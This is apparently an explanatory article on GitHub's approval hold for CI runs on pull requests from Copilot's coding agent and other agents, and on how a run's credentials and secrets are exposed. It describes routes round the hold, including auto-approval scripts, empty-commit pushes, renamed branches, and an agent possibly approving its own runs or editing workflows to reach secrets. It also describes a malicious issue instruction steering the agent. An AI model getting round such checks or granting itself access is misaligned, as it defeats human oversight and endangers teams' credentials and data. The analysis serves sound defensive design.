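These rules are largely the same today. GitHub's *Troubleshooting failures when Dependabot triggers existing workflows* suggests that a team with failing runs can skip the workflow for Dependabot, split it into two steps using `pull_request_target`, or give it the credentials it needs. The simplest way to do the last is to store a Dependabot secret under the same name as the ordinary secret, so the workflow file works unchanged for both people and the bot.

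The two credentials can grant different levels of access. The team with the storage tests could give Dependabot a key to an empty test bucket and keep its usual key for colleagues. `cloud-test` would then run on Dependabot's pull requests without putting customers' files at risk.

The table compares this design with a hold on pull requests from branches in the same repository, the kind of hold GitHub later applied to Copilot.

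| | Hold until someone approves | Dependabot's restricted run |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that need no credentials | Work after approval | Work at once |
| Tests that need a secret | Work after approval, with the usual secret | Fail until the team stores a Dependabot secret |
| Steps that write to the repository | Work after approval, if the token allows it | Fail unless the workflow file grants write access |
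| Who must act | Someone with write access, for each held run | Someone who manages the workflows or secrets, usually once |
| If nobody acts | No test results | Results from some tests and failures from the rest |
| What protects the secrets | The judgement of the person who approves | The run gets only credentials chosen for Dependabot |

The two designs also treat re-runs differently. If a Dependabot run fails for lack of a secret, a maintainer can't fix this by re-running it, because GitHub gives the new attempt the same limited access no matter who requests it. Somebody has to change the configuration, which is less convenient but prevents a maintainer from releasing the usual secrets with one careless click.

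Dependabot's design is clearly better for a project with many routine updates and few tests that need credentials. The team sets it up once, and most results arrive without anyone's help. It works less well if the important tests all need powerful credentials, because the team must then either merge without those tests or store the same credentials for Dependabot, which removes most of the protection.

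Teams can also undermine the design by trusting the bot's name elsewhere. In Valsorda's survey, the Kong Ingress Controller project had limited a `pull_request_target` workflow to trusted users, but an attacker got past the check by impersonating Dependabot. The project had already fixed the workflow, but the attacker used an old branch that still contained the earlier version. Valsorda advised leaving Dependabot off lists of trusted users.

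The rules GitHub relaxed for Dependabot in October 2021 allow write access for the token to be set in the workflow file. Dependabot mostly changes version numbers, but under the same rules, a coding agent that can edit workflow files could give its own code a token with write access. To prevent this, GitHub would have to apply the stricter limit it uses for forks.

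## GitHub holds its own coding agent's runs, from April 2025

On 15 April 2025, GitHub announced that Copilot's activity would no longer start workflows without somebody's approval. GitHub gave the change a few lines in a round-up of GitHub Actions news, labelled it a public preview and gave no reason for it. GitHub called the agent Copilot coding agent until 2026 and now calls it Copilot cloud agent.

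### What happens to a held run

When Copilot opens a pull request or pushes to one, GitHub creates a run for each workflow that the event would normally start. It marks these runs `action_required` before any job begins, so no runner has executed the new code and no job has received a token or a secret.

GitHub stores `action_required` as the run's conclusion, a field that normally holds a result such as `success`. In the examples in GitHub's *REST API endpoints for workflow runs*, the field is empty while a run is queued. A held run therefore has a conclusion before it has done anything, and a script that treats every run with a conclusion as finished could misread it. A program can also request all runs with this conclusion to quickly find those that need approval.

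On the website, held runs appear in the pull request's merge box, the panel that shows whether the change is ready to merge. When someone presses "Approve and run workflows", the jobs start with the credentials they normally use.

The announcement first says that administrators must approve the runs, then that anyone with write access can. The second version is correct, according to GitHub's current pages on the agent's safeguards and its *Application card*, which describes how its agents work and what limits them. Only administrators can turn off the hold for a repository.

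A program can also approve a run through the API. To do this, a fine-grained token (one whose owner chooses each permission separately) needs only write permission for GitHub Actions. The API documentation still describes this request as a way to approve a newcomer's run from a public fork, but according to the April 2025 announcement, it works on any held run. GitHub's later explanation of the hold refers to approval by a human, but a team could write a script that approves every run as soon as it appears, much as mheap's action did for forks.

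As with runs from forks, GitHub deletes a run that nobody approves within 30 days, leaving the pull request without a result from it. If a team requires its tests to pass before a merge, it can't merge the change in this state, because Copilot's pull requests are subject to the same required checks as everyone else's. Otherwise, the team could merge the code without ever running CI on it.

### The agent's own session

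Copilot may already have run many of the project's tests before anyone sees the pull request. It works in a session, a temporary environment where it can edit files, run tests and use linters (tools that look for common mistakes in code) without anyone's approval. Unreviewed code can therefore still run in the session, and the hold only keeps it from running in CI, where it could use the repository's credentials.

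The two are easy to confuse because the session also runs on GitHub Actions, as Microsoft notes in its training material. They differ in what starts them and what they can reach:

| | Copilot's session | The repository's CI run |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A task or a comment from someone with write access, or an automation | A push or another event, followed by a run approval |
| What decides which tests run | Copilot | The workflow files |
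| Secrets | Only those the team has added to an environment named `copilot` | Those that the workflow file includes |
| Access to the repository | Read access, plus pushes to one branch | Whatever the job's `GITHUB_TOKEN` allows |
| Internet access | Limited by a firewall, unless the team changes it | Whatever the runner can reach |

The separation works only if the team keeps powerful credentials out of the `copilot` environment. A developer might put the storage tests' cloud key there so that Copilot could run `cloud-test` itself. A helper that empties the bucket would then run with that key before anyone had seen the helper's code. The firewall would help little, because it would have to let the session contact the storage service for the tests to work. A token with write permission for GitHub Actions would also be a poor choice, because Copilot could probably use it to approve its own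 runs.

During the session, GitHub also checks the new code automatically. It uses CodeQL, its code analysis tool, to look for security flaws, compares new dependencies with a database of known vulnerabilities and malware, and searches for exposed credentials. Copilot code review, a separate tool, also reviews the code. These checks are useful but would probably miss the problem in the storage example, because it depends on what the team's cloud key allows.

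### One pull request with two pushes

Suppose leftover files keep breaking the storage tests. A developer describes the problem in an issue, GitHub's form for reporting bugs and requesting work, and assigns the issue to Copilot. Copilot creates a branch and changes the helper to clear the in-memory fake bucket before each test. The quick tests pass, but Copilot can't run the cloud tests because its session has no cloud credential. It pushes the change in a draft pull request and asks the developer to review it.

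GitHub has created a run for this push and is holding it. The repository's two jobs, `test` and `cloud-test`, are in the same workflow and share a run, so the developer can't use the button to start one without the other. She reads the change, sees that it clears only memory, and approves the run. `test` passes, but `cloud-test` fails on some old files in the real bucket, a failure Copilot couldn't have found in its session.

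She mentions `@copilot` in a comment and asks it to deal with those files too. Copilot starts a new session with the context of the last one and, by default, pushes its next commit to the same branch. GitHub creates another run, which also waits for approval. Her first approval doesn't carry over because an approval applies to one run, not to the pull request. Each run tests a particular commit, and the API's approval request takes a single run's ID.

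The second approval matters more than the first here because the second commit deletes files from the real bucket. If her first approval had covered the whole pull request, even a helper that emptied the bucket would have run immediately with the cloud key. She checks that the new version deletes only files that the tests created, then approves the run, and both jobs pass.

GitHub's general advice on working with the agent includes batching review comments instead of submitting them one by one. This should also reduce the number of approvals, since each separate request can lead to another push and another held run.

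The developer could also have fixed the helper herself and pushed to Copilot's branch. GitHub describes the hold as applying when Copilot pushes, so her own commit would presumably start CI at once. The run would test everything on the branch, including any Copilot code she hadn't read, so it would be safer to review that code before pushing.

Before the merge, a person has to mark Copilot's draft pull request as ready for review, because Copilot can't. If the repository requires merge approvals, the developer's own doesn't count, so a colleague has to give one (GitHub, *Review output from Copilot*). GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that teams can let Copilot code review give an approval that counts. This is off by default, and GitHub dismisses the approval if someone pushes new commits. The merge approval doesn't replace the approval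 to run workflows.

GitHub says that a human must merge the draft pull requests Copilot creates. However, *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026), which compares the documentation and legal terms of several coding agents, reports that a user of the Copilot desktop app can tell an agent session to fix whatever is blocking a pull request and merge it as soon as GitHub's rules permit. The user still gives the instruction but may not be present when the merge happens.

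### Can the person who assigned the task approve its runs?

The person who assigns Copilot a task can almost certainly approve its workflow runs too, although GitHub doesn't say so explicitly. The only requirement GitHub gives for approving a run is write access, which a person also needs to assign Copilot a task. The review page is also written for the person who requested the work. On that page, GitHub tells them that their merge approval won't count, then tells them to press "Approve and run workflows".

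Microsoft's training page says that the requester "can't approve it", which refers to the merge rather than the workflow runs. The line could be misread because it comes straight after a description of run approval, but the page later connects the restriction to the rules on required approvals.

There is a good reason to treat merges and CI runs differently. Without the restriction on merges, a developer could get around a rule that a second person must review all code by having Copilot write a change and approving it herself. CI has no similar rule, so a developer with write access could push the same code under her own name and its tests would start without anyone's approval.

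This means one person can give Copilot a task and then approve a CI run that gives its code access to the team's secrets. She knows what the change is supposed to do, so she is well placed to notice anything that doesn't belong, but she is also waiting for the result. A team that wants a second person to look before any secrets are at risk would need another control, such as a required reviewer for the environment that holds them.

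### What the approver should inspect

GitHub gives the approver the same brief instructions as for forks: inspect the changes, and be especially alert to those in `.github/workflows/`.

In the storage example, a few new lines in the workflow file could pass the cloud key to `test`, which has never needed it, or give the job's token write access. An approver should look for newly requested secrets, wider token permissions, and steps that download something or send data elsewhere. A change to the runner also matters if it moves a job from GitHub's temporary machines to a machine on the company's network.

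The emphasis on workflow files suits forks better, because their runs normally have no access to secrets. On a Copilot pull request, an approver who checked only the workflow directory would miss the dangerous helper. The approver should also check test helpers, build scripts, dependencies and the configuration files of the tools that CI runs.

For each of these, the approver needs to know which credentials the affected job will have. A diff doesn't show this, so someone who doesn't know the project's CI has to open the workflow file even if the pull request doesn't change it.

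On a second push, the approver can concentrate on the new commits if they read the earlier ones carefully before approving the first run. Otherwise, they should read the whole change, because the new run executes all of it.

In describing its safeguards, GitHub says that workflows don't start until someone has reviewed the code and pressed the button, but it can enforce only the button press. Farrag and Saber write that the control "compels a click, not a demonstrated judgement". The API's approval request has no field for a reason, although GitHub does keep a reviewer's comment when someone approves the use of an environment.

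### Is Copilot like an outside contributor?

GitHub explained the hold in March 2026, when it let administrators remove it. According to *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open source project because workflows may have access to tokens, secrets or repository permissions.

The comparison is fair for the code, because in both cases nobody on the team has read it when the pull request opens. A stranger may also have influenced what Copilot wrote. Anyone can usually open an issue in a public repository, and a member may assign it to Copilot. GitHub removes text hidden in HTML comments and keeps Copilot from seeing comments by people without write access, but Copilot still takes the issue's visible text as its task. If a member assigns a long issue without reading it carefully, Copilot could put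 a stranger's harmful request into code on a branch inside the repository.

In other ways, Copilot is more like a colleague. A member has normally asked for its pull request, unlike a stranger's, and knows roughly which files it should change. GitHub often treats the pull request as that member's work. It names the member as co-author of Copilot's commits and doesn't count the member's approval toward merging. Since June 2026, a search for a person's pull requests has also included those that Copilot opened at their direction, according to GitHub's *Copilot authored pull requests now included in author searches* (2026).

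The comparison is most misleading about what happens after approval. GitHub holds Copilot's run as it would an outsider's, but once approved, the run gets whatever access the workflow gives to a colleague's branch, while a run from a fork keeps its limits. A maintainer who has approved hundreds of newcomers' runs may have learned that a mistake wastes little more than computing time, but the same mistake on a Copilot pull request could expose the team's cloud key.

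GitHub's default exemption for people who have already contributed doesn't apply to Copilot, however many of its pull requests the team has merged. This stricter rule makes sense because Copilot's good work on one issue is weak evidence of what it will do on the next, particularly if someone else wrote the instructions. The hold also applies by default in private repositories, where approval for forks is optional and there may never have been an outside contributor.

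The colleague comparison is weakest for automations, which start Copilot on a schedule or in response to an event, without a person requesting each task. GitHub attributes the resulting pull requests to whoever created the automation and, by default, ignores events from people without write access. But one automation can open an issue or a pull request that triggers another. GitHub keeps the hold on these pull requests so that such a chain can't start the repository's workflows by itself. The person who approves the run may be the first to see both the task and the code.

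## Which agents' pull requests are held and which are not

Whether GitHub holds a run depends on the account and credential behind the pull request, not on whether an agent wrote the code. GitHub holds the run if Copilot pushes the new storage helper. But if a developer has Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write the same helper on her laptop and then pushes it with her own credentials, the run starts at once and `cloud-test` gets the cloud key.

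GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* gives the general rule for automated pull requests. When a workflow opens or updates a pull request with its `GITHUB_TOKEN`, GitHub creates the `pull_request` runs but holds them for approval. The runs start without approval if the automation instead uses a personal access token, which acts for the person who created it, or a token from a GitHub App, an integration with its own name and permissions.

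GitHub limits what the `GITHUB_TOKEN` can start to prevent loops, in which one workflow's push starts another workflow, which pushes again. The rule wasn't originally about risky code. The limit used to be stricter. On Enterprise Server 3.20, which companies install on their own machines, these pull requests still start no runs, according to that version's edition of GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*.

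### Agents that work inside GitHub

According to GitHub's *About Copilot automations*, the default hold on Copilot cloud agent's workflow runs also applies to automations, whose pull requests show the automation's creator as the author. The displayed author therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether GitHub will hold a run.

On GitHub, developers can also assign issues to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex or mention them in pull requests. Both agents are still in public preview. In February, GitHub (2026) said that they run on the same platform as Copilot, under the same governance. GitHub says that they have the same security protections and limitations as Copilot cloud agent, which very probably include the hold on workflow runs, but it doesn't mention run approval specifically.

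It isn't certain that runs on Claude's and Codex's pull requests are held, because enabling either agent installs a GitHub App for it, and runs triggered with an App's token normally start at once. GitHub doesn't explain how this fits with its statement about shared protections, but the statement is the better guide because GitHub wrote it for these agents. These Apps don't appear in the account's list of installed Apps, although the audit log records what they do.

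In June, GitHub (2026) introduced agent apps, which let other companies offer their own agents on GitHub. A user starts one in the same way, by assigning it an issue, mentioning it in a comment or giving it a prompt. GitHub says Copilot cloud agent powers these apps, but also that each is a GitHub App the user authorizes to act on their behalf. It doesn't say which of these identities determines whether CI waits for approval. CI probably waits, because GitHub describes run approval as applying to all Copilot cloud agent work. A team could check by having the app open a harmless pull request and seeing whether the approval button appears.

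### Agents that connect from outside

Other agents run on their vendor's servers or a developer's computer and connect to GitHub from there. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) lists the traces such agents leave in repositories. Google's Jules appears on commits as `google-labs-jules`, Devin as `devin-ai-integration` and Cursor as `cursor`.

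These names suggest that the products have their own identities on GitHub, but the name on a commit doesn't show which token opened the pull request. If one of these agents uses a GitHub App with write access, pushes a branch to the repository and opens a pull request with the App's token, the tests start immediately and get the same secrets as a colleague's tests.

GitHub is therefore stricter with its own agent than with a competitor's that connects in this way. An administrator who installs the App and gives it write access has arguably accepted the risk, but the same could be said of one who chooses to enable Copilot, and GitHub still holds Copilot's runs. In either case, nobody may have read the code.

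An agent on a developer's computer often has no separate identity. Robbes and colleagues explain that agents commonly commit by running ordinary commands in the developer's shell. If the agent then pushes with the developer's credentials, GitHub treats the push as coming from someone with write access and starts CI. This happens in the Claude Code example at the start of this section, and it would also happen in a Codex or Cursor session that used the developer's credentials.

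This is reasonable if the developer reads the change before it leaves her computer, because she has then checked it at least as much as someone who presses the approval button. It is much less reasonable if she leaves an agent working overnight with her personal access token. GitHub can't tell the two cases apart, and the agent's code may reach the cloud key hours before she wakes up.

An agent's pull request **from a fork** falls under the rules for outside contributors. Under the default setting for public repositories, a pull request from an agent's own new account is held, as any newcomer's would be, but the run starts immediately if an established contributor submits code that an agent wrote. Running without approval matters less for a fork than for a branch in the same repository, because runs from forks normally get no secrets.

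### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs coding agents in GitHub Actions. A maintainer describes a job in plain English, such as writing missing tests, and the tool turns the description into an ordinary workflow file. *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GitHub took the tool out of public preview on 28 October and made it available on its Free, Team and Enterprise plans.

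The agent works in a sandbox, by default with read-only access to the repository, and doesn't open the pull request itself. Its changes go into a patch, a file that lists the edits. GitHub (2026) says a separate job first scans the proposed changes for threats. A job with write permission then applies the patch to a new branch, pushes the branch and opens a draft pull request.

That job also rejects patches to certain files. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* lists the files an agent can't change by default, including dependency lists, agents' instruction files and everything in `.github`. An agent therefore can't edit a CI workflow to give its tests another secret. It could still change the storage helper, which is an ordinary test file, and `cloud-test` would run the new version with the key it already has. These safeguards only limit what the agent can propose, so a team still needs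 some control over when CI runs it.

The safeguards also depend on how the team sets up each workflow. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that they don't cover write permissions a workflow gives the agent directly or custom jobs the team adds.

By default, the job opens the pull request with the `GITHUB_TOKEN`, so GitHub holds the CI runs. Until June 2026, GitHub didn't start CI runs for these pull requests at all, and it acknowledged in *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* that people could accidentally merge them without CI.

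A team can start CI automatically by having the workflow push an empty commit. GitHub's *Triggering CI*, which predates the June change, describes how to do this with a second credential, either a personal access token or a GitHub App. After opening the pull request, the workflow uses that credential to push the commit. CI then tests the whole branch, including the agent's code, and no one has to approve the run, even though the code is unchanged.

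The team can instead use the second credential for the whole operation, which makes the credential's owner the author of the pull request. GitHub warns that this grants more permissions than the empty-commit method does.

The product's name is a poor guide to whether GitHub will hold CI on an agent's pull request. GitHub says that Claude Code can do the work in an agentic workflow, so GitHub may hold CI on a pull request that Claude Code opens that way but start it at once on one opened from a laptop. An agentic workflow can also pass a task to Copilot, which then opens the pull request, according to GitHub's *Copilot Cloud Agent*. The workflow needs a personal access token to start Copilot, but Copilot's usual hold should still apply because Copilot pushes the code.

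### The cases compared

The table shows what happens to an ordinary `pull_request` workflow under the default settings documented in 2026. The agent's branch is in the repository that the pull request targets, except in the row for forks.

| Who or what opens the pull request | Examples | CI runs | How certain this is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent, including automations | Copilot | Held | GitHub states it |
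| Another agent offered inside GitHub | Claude, Codex | Probably held | **Unconfirmed:** GitHub says the agents share Copilot's protections but doesn't name run approval |
| A partner's agent app | Agents from other companies | Probably held | **Unconfirmed:** GitHub says only that Copilot cloud agent powers the app |
| A GitHub App with write access, connecting from outside | Possibly Devin, Jules and Cursor | Start at once | GitHub states the rule for App tokens. **Unconfirmed:** which credential each product uses |
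| A developer's account or personal access token | Claude Code on a laptop, or any agent with her credentials | Start at once | GitHub states the rule for personal tokens, and a push with her own login looks like her own work |
| An account working from a fork | Any agent | Held or started, depending on the account's history and the repository's settings | GitHub states it for contributors in general |
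| Agentic Workflows with the `GITHUB_TOKEN` | Claude Code running in a workflow | Held | GitHub states the rule for this token |
| Agentic Workflows with a personal or App token | The same agent with the extra empty commit | Start at once | GitHub states it |
| A workflow using the `GITHUB_TOKEN` on Enterprise Server 3.20 | Any agent run this way | Do not start | GitHub states it |

### Recognising an agent's pull request

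GitHub could hold every agent's runs if it could reliably recognise agents' pull requests. Robbes and colleagues had a similar problem in measuring how widely people use coding agents. They read the agents' documentation, examined repositories that used agents, and tested possible signs of agent use by searching GitHub.

Some coding agents leave instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md`, others add their names to commits or label pull requests, and many use recognisable branch names. From these traces, the researchers estimated that between 15% and 19% of GitHub projects showed signs of coding agents in October 2025.

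But these signs can easily be missing. Some agents don't sign their commits, and a developer can turn the signature off in others. The researchers found instruction files in which developers told the agent never to sign. More than 40% of the projects with some sign of an agent had none in their commits, although some of those projects may not have been using the agent. The researchers estimated that a fifth of projects with agent instruction or configuration files kept all of them out of the shared repository.

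Different agents also need different searches. For Codex, the researchers got about 2.1 million matches for branches beginning with `codex/`, but only 305 for an OpenAI address on commits. These counts are rough and may include false matches, but searching commits alone would clearly miss most of Codex's work. Claude Code had the opposite pattern, with about 2.7 million matches for one Anthropic address on commits and only about 20,700 for branches. It was the most widely adopted agent in their research, but it had no built-in way to open pull requests until 29 September 2025. Before then, developers who used it typically had to open pull requests themselves, so a hold based on the pull request's author would have missed them.

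Missing some agents only makes a researcher's estimate too low, but if a security control misses one, the agent's code may run with the team's secrets. Anyone can avoid the hold in seconds by renaming the branch and removing the signature. An attacker would do this, and an impatient developer might too if the hold delayed her tests. Reviewers would then lose a useful sign that a machine had written the code.

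GitHub could still use these signs to prevent accidents. A developer whose agent writes a careless helper usually has no reason to hide the agent, so holding every branch that begins with `codex/` would catch some mistakes. If the rule held a person's work by mistake, somebody would have to give one unnecessary approval. But the rule couldn't guarantee that no agent's code runs before somebody approves it.

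Judging the code itself wouldn't help much either. Robbes and colleagues suggest looking for signs such as unusually thorough commit messages and emojis, but they expect an arms race as models improve. GitHub can identify which credential made a push much more reliably than whether an agent wrote the code. A team that wants approval for agents' runs therefore has to keep its agents from using people's credentials.

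### CI systems other than GitHub Actions

Many teams keep their code on GitHub but run some or all of their CI on a separate service. GitHub typically notifies that service when someone pushes code, and the service's own rules determine whether a build starts. GitHub describes its hold only for GitHub Actions workflows, so the hold almost certainly doesn't stop builds on an external service, although GitHub doesn't say so.

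This could mislead an approver. Suppose the team runs `test` on GitHub Actions and `cloud-test` on another service. Copilot pushes the dangerous helper, and GitHub shows the "Approve and run workflows" button. While the developer reads the change, `cloud-test` may already be running the helper and emptying the bucket. She would need to check the other service's rules to know whether the helper can run there before she approves.

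By 2019, CircleCI and Azure Pipelines had introduced controls designed for outside contributors. CircleCI's limits apply to forks, so they don't cover an agent's branch in the same repository. Azure Pipelines would presumably treat an agent with a developer's account as a member of the team. It is unconfirmed whether CircleCI, Azure Pipelines or GitLab had added a separate rule for coding agents by late 2026.

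Buildkite, another CI service, lets teams restrict the secrets themselves. Since 28 September, people who manage a pipeline have been able to create secrets in its settings (Buildkite, 2026). They can limit each secret to builds from a certain branch, queue, source or creator. If a team limits its cloud key to builds of the main branch, an agent's code can't get the key from a build of its own branch. Limiting the key by creator is weaker, because an agent that works under a developer's account may count as that developer.

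Buildkite can also run GitHub Actions workflow files and has a command for moving their secrets to Buildkite. A team that switches could keep the same two jobs and cloud key but lose GitHub's hold on workflow runs from agent pull requests. It should set limits on the key before Buildkite runs the first agent pull request.

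## The cost of waiting, and how teams configure around the hold

While GitHub holds a run, nobody knows whether the change passes CI. The reviewer may spend time reading code that doesn't work, and Copilot can't start fixing any CI failures. If an approved run fails, Copilot has to push a correction, and GitHub holds the run for that push too. In 2026, GitHub acknowledged that the hold "slows down the feedback loop" for checking Copilot's work.

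### How the delay adds up

In a hypothetical case, Copilot needs six pushes before a change passes. Each CI run waits 45 minutes for approval and then takes 12 minutes, so the six rounds take 342 minutes, or almost six hours. Without the hold, they would take 72 minutes.

The table starts from this example and then changes one hypothetical number at a time.

| Case | With the hold | Without the hold |
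|---|---|---|
| Six pushes, 12 minutes of CI, 45 minutes' wait | 342 minutes | 72 minutes |
| CI takes only 6 minutes | 306 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Somebody approves after 10 minutes | 132 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Copilot needs only three pushes | 171 minutes | 36 minutes |

A team that keeps the hold gains little from faster tests. It gains much more if people approve runs promptly or if Copilot makes fewer failing pushes.

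The calculation leaves out the time Copilot spends working and the time before somebody asks it to. GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* (2026) gives "@copilot Fix the failing tests" as an example of a comment that starts a repair. Even without the hold, somebody usually has to notice the failure and write the comment, so 72 minutes is a best case. With the hold, that person has to come back twice in each round, once to approve the run and again at least 12 minutes later to read the result.

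These interruptions are a separate problem from the delay. A developer with five such pull requests open would have to approve 30 runs. That many requests would probably bother her even if she has other work to do and doesn't mind each change taking six hours.

### Complaints from users

One user on GitHub's community forum wrote that their team wanted the test scripts in their organization's repository to run as soon as a Copilot pull request was ready for review, but the workflow waited for someone to approve it. The user asked why GitHub still treated Copilot as a first-time contributor after the team had merged its earlier pull requests, and why they had to approve the workflow again when Copilot changed the same pull request.

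The people who replied were right that GitHub intended this and that each approval covers a single run, but they suggested poor workarounds. One was to switch the workflow to `pull_request_target`, which GitHub doesn't hold. To test Copilot's code that way, the team would have to repeat the mistake that let an attacker steal SpotBugs's token.

Another suggestion was to relax the organization's approval rule for forks. This would have let more strangers' runs start, but it probably wouldn't have released Copilot's runs, because Copilot's branch isn't in a fork. A third suggestion was to start CI on `push`, which probably wouldn't have worked either, since GitHub describes the hold as covering workflows in general when Copilot pushes. At the time, GitHub offered no setting for Copilot alone.

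The developers of GitHub Agentic Workflows have the same problem in their own repository. *Daily Copilot Agent Session Analysis* (2026), a machine-written report, examined 50 workflow runs there on 2 June and found that 78% had stopped for approval. Eight of the 11 that started succeeded. The 25 May report found that 96% of runs were held, and the only two that did any work crashed.

These percentages exaggerate how much testing the hold delayed. The held workflows on 2 June included some that moderate content, label closed pull requests or update descriptions, and all 50 runs came from three branches. The reports omit how long the runs waited, and somebody may have approved some of them later.

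Another automated report from June described Copilot pushing three batches of changes to one branch without waiting for results, a case the calculation above doesn't allow for. This left 11 runs held and no way to tell from them whether any of the changes worked. The report proposed approving Copilot's runs automatically.

### How often agents' runs fail

The number of rounds depends on how often CI fails. Two studies started from the same collection of 33,596 agent pull requests but reached very different figures for Copilot. *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows* (Shah, Habib and colleagues, 2026) examined 61,837 runs, and *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) examined 99,930. The ranges in the last column depend on whether the pull request changed a GitHub Actions file.

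| Agent | Successful runs, Shah and colleagues | Successful runs, Ghaleb |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 93% | 69–75% |
| Devin | 77% | 81–83% |
| Cursor | 72% | 79–83% |
| Codex | 94%, from only 180 runs | 64% |
| Claude Code | 65%, from only 37 runs | 72–78% |

The difference probably comes from which runs each study counted. Shah and colleagues kept only runs that the agent had triggered and that ended in success or failure. This removed about 9,400 runs with other outcomes, including any still on hold. If people mostly approve runs for changes that already look good, the remaining Copilot runs would look better than Copilot's work as a whole.

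Ghaleb counted completed runs, including cancelled ones. GitHub gives a held run a conclusion before it starts, so Ghaleb may have counted some held runs as unsuccessful. That would lower Copilot's figure more than the others, but this is only a guess, because Ghaleb lists the outcomes as success, failure or cancelled, with no separate outcome for held runs.

Both studies also describe the agents of 2025, and newer ones may well fail less often. Even if most individual runs pass, a fair number of pushes can still include a failed run. If a push starts five workflows and each has an independent 93% chance of passing, all five pass only about 70% of the time. Workflows that test the same code tend to fail together, so the share of pushes with no failures would be somewhat higher.

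*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that agents' unmerged pull requests are more likely than merged ones to have several failing checks. But people seldom give CI as the reason for rejecting one. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) attributes only 21 rejected fixes, or 6.9% of its sample, to CI failure. In another 23 cases, the agent had broken down, become unreachable or produced faulty output.

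### How long people take to respond

Nobody seems to have published measurements of how long held runs wait for approval, but studies of merge times give a rough idea of how quickly people respond to agents' pull requests.

In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of opening. For those that received a review or comment, the median time to merge was 2.2 hours. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which covered only performance fixes, found a median of 1.2 hours for merged pull requests and 24.3 hours for rejected ones.

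The 45-minute wait in the example is therefore plausible for a pull request that people discuss. It would be too long for one that someone is ready to merge within six minutes, since that person is already on the page and could approve the run at once. But 12 minutes of CI wouldn't finish before such a merge even without a hold. Some of these quick merges may have been made by bots, because the records don't separate automatic merges from human ones.

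Automated reviewers respond sooner than most people. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found a median wait of between one and five minutes for the first AI review, although Copilot's reviews took 17.7 minutes. A developer may therefore have comments on the code long before a test result. The comments can point out a likely bug, but she won't know whether the project's tests pass until they run.

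### Switching off the hold

On 13 March 2026, GitHub began letting administrators remove the hold for a repository. In the repository's settings, they open the cloud agent page under "Copilot" and turn off "Require approval for workflow runs". CI then starts as soon as Copilot pushes. GitHub still holds Copilot's runs by default.

GitHub warns on the settings page that unreviewed code from Copilot may then gain write access to the repository or access to its secrets. An administrator can't judge this risk just by checking which secrets the current workflows use, because Copilot could edit the workflow file.

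An edited workflow could access any secret stored for the repository and any organization secret available to it. Copilot is unlikely to make such an edit by accident, but a malicious instruction in an issue might lead it to.

The case for switching off the hold is strongest in a repository where CI can't reach anything valuable. If the tests run on GitHub's temporary machines, the code is public and there are no secrets to steal, the worst likely result of an unapproved run is some wasted computing time. Holding the run would delay the change by hours and add almost no protection.

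The argument is also stronger if the team's developers already push code from Claude Code or Codex under their own accounts, since GitHub doesn't hold the workflow runs those pushes trigger. A team that accepts this but still requires approval for Copilot's runs is protecting itself from only one of its agents. It could reasonably limit what all of its agents can access and stop requiring approval for Copilot's runs.

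The hold is most worth keeping when a repository has powerful secrets that the team can't quickly move. A 45-minute wait is annoying, but the storage helper in the earlier example could delete customers' files in seconds. The hold gives approvers a chance to prevent this, but only if they look at the changes before approving. It also needs no setup, which matters to a team that has never listed what its workflows can access.

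I think GitHub chose the right default, since it can't tell from outside whether a repository's secrets are well protected, and a team that has protected them can change the setting in a minute.

Some teams keep the setting on but approve runs by script, as mheap's action did for forks in 2021. If the script approves everything, this is no safer than switching off the hold, and the team has another token to manage. In at least one project, a reviewer's acceptance of the code triggers a workflow that approves the waiting runs and then merges the pull request if it qualifies. Somebody has to accept the code before it runs, but they must do so without seeing any test results.

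Neither the switch nor a script helps Copilot see results from a separate CI service. In *Making buildkite results visible to Github Coding Agent*, a post on Buildkite's forum, ianwremmel complained that the agent was hampered because it didn't know the results of its Buildkite jobs. The reply explained how to show a build's status on the pull request but said that, to the writer's knowledge, the agent couldn't open the build to check individual jobs. A person might then have to copy the error message into a comment, even though the build started without approval.

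### Running more checks before the push

Copilot can find some failures during its session, before there are any workflow runs to hold. According to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools*, Copilot tries to fix any problems that the project's tests and GitHub's validation tools find before it asks for a review. GitHub's tools, such as CodeQL, are free and on by default.

Since 18 March 2026, administrators have been able to choose which of these tools run. GitHub gives the example of turning off CodeQL on a project where it takes a long time. For a team that keeps the hold, this could lose more time than it saves. If CodeQL took 10 minutes in each of six sessions, it would add an hour, about as much as a single held round in the example. It would make up that time if it prevented slightly more than one failed push, and it might also find a security flaw that the project's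 CI would miss.

The session's tests are useful only if Copilot can build the project. A team can prepare the environment with a file called `copilot-setup-steps.yml`. Microsoft's (2025) example file for .NET downloads the repository and any repositories inside it, installs the right version of .NET, and leaves a place for the build commands. Copilot then starts with a working copy and can rebuild only what it changes.

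This preparation seems to matter a lot. Microsoft's .NET team described ten months and 878 Copilot pull requests in `dotnet/runtime`, the repository for the platform's core. According to a summary on daily.dev, a site for developers, proper setup instructions raised the success rate from 41.7% to about 71%. "Success" seems to mean that the team merged the pull request, not that CI passed on the first push. Copilot probably improved during those ten months too, so better instructions may not explain the whole rise.

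The session checks restore some of the feedback that the hold delays, and they don't give Copilot's code any new access as long as the team keeps valuable credentials out of the `copilot` environment. They can't fully replace CI, because Copilot still can't run tests such as `cloud-test` in the session and may miss failures that appear only on another operating system or in a configuration the session doesn't have.

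### Separating the tests that need secrets

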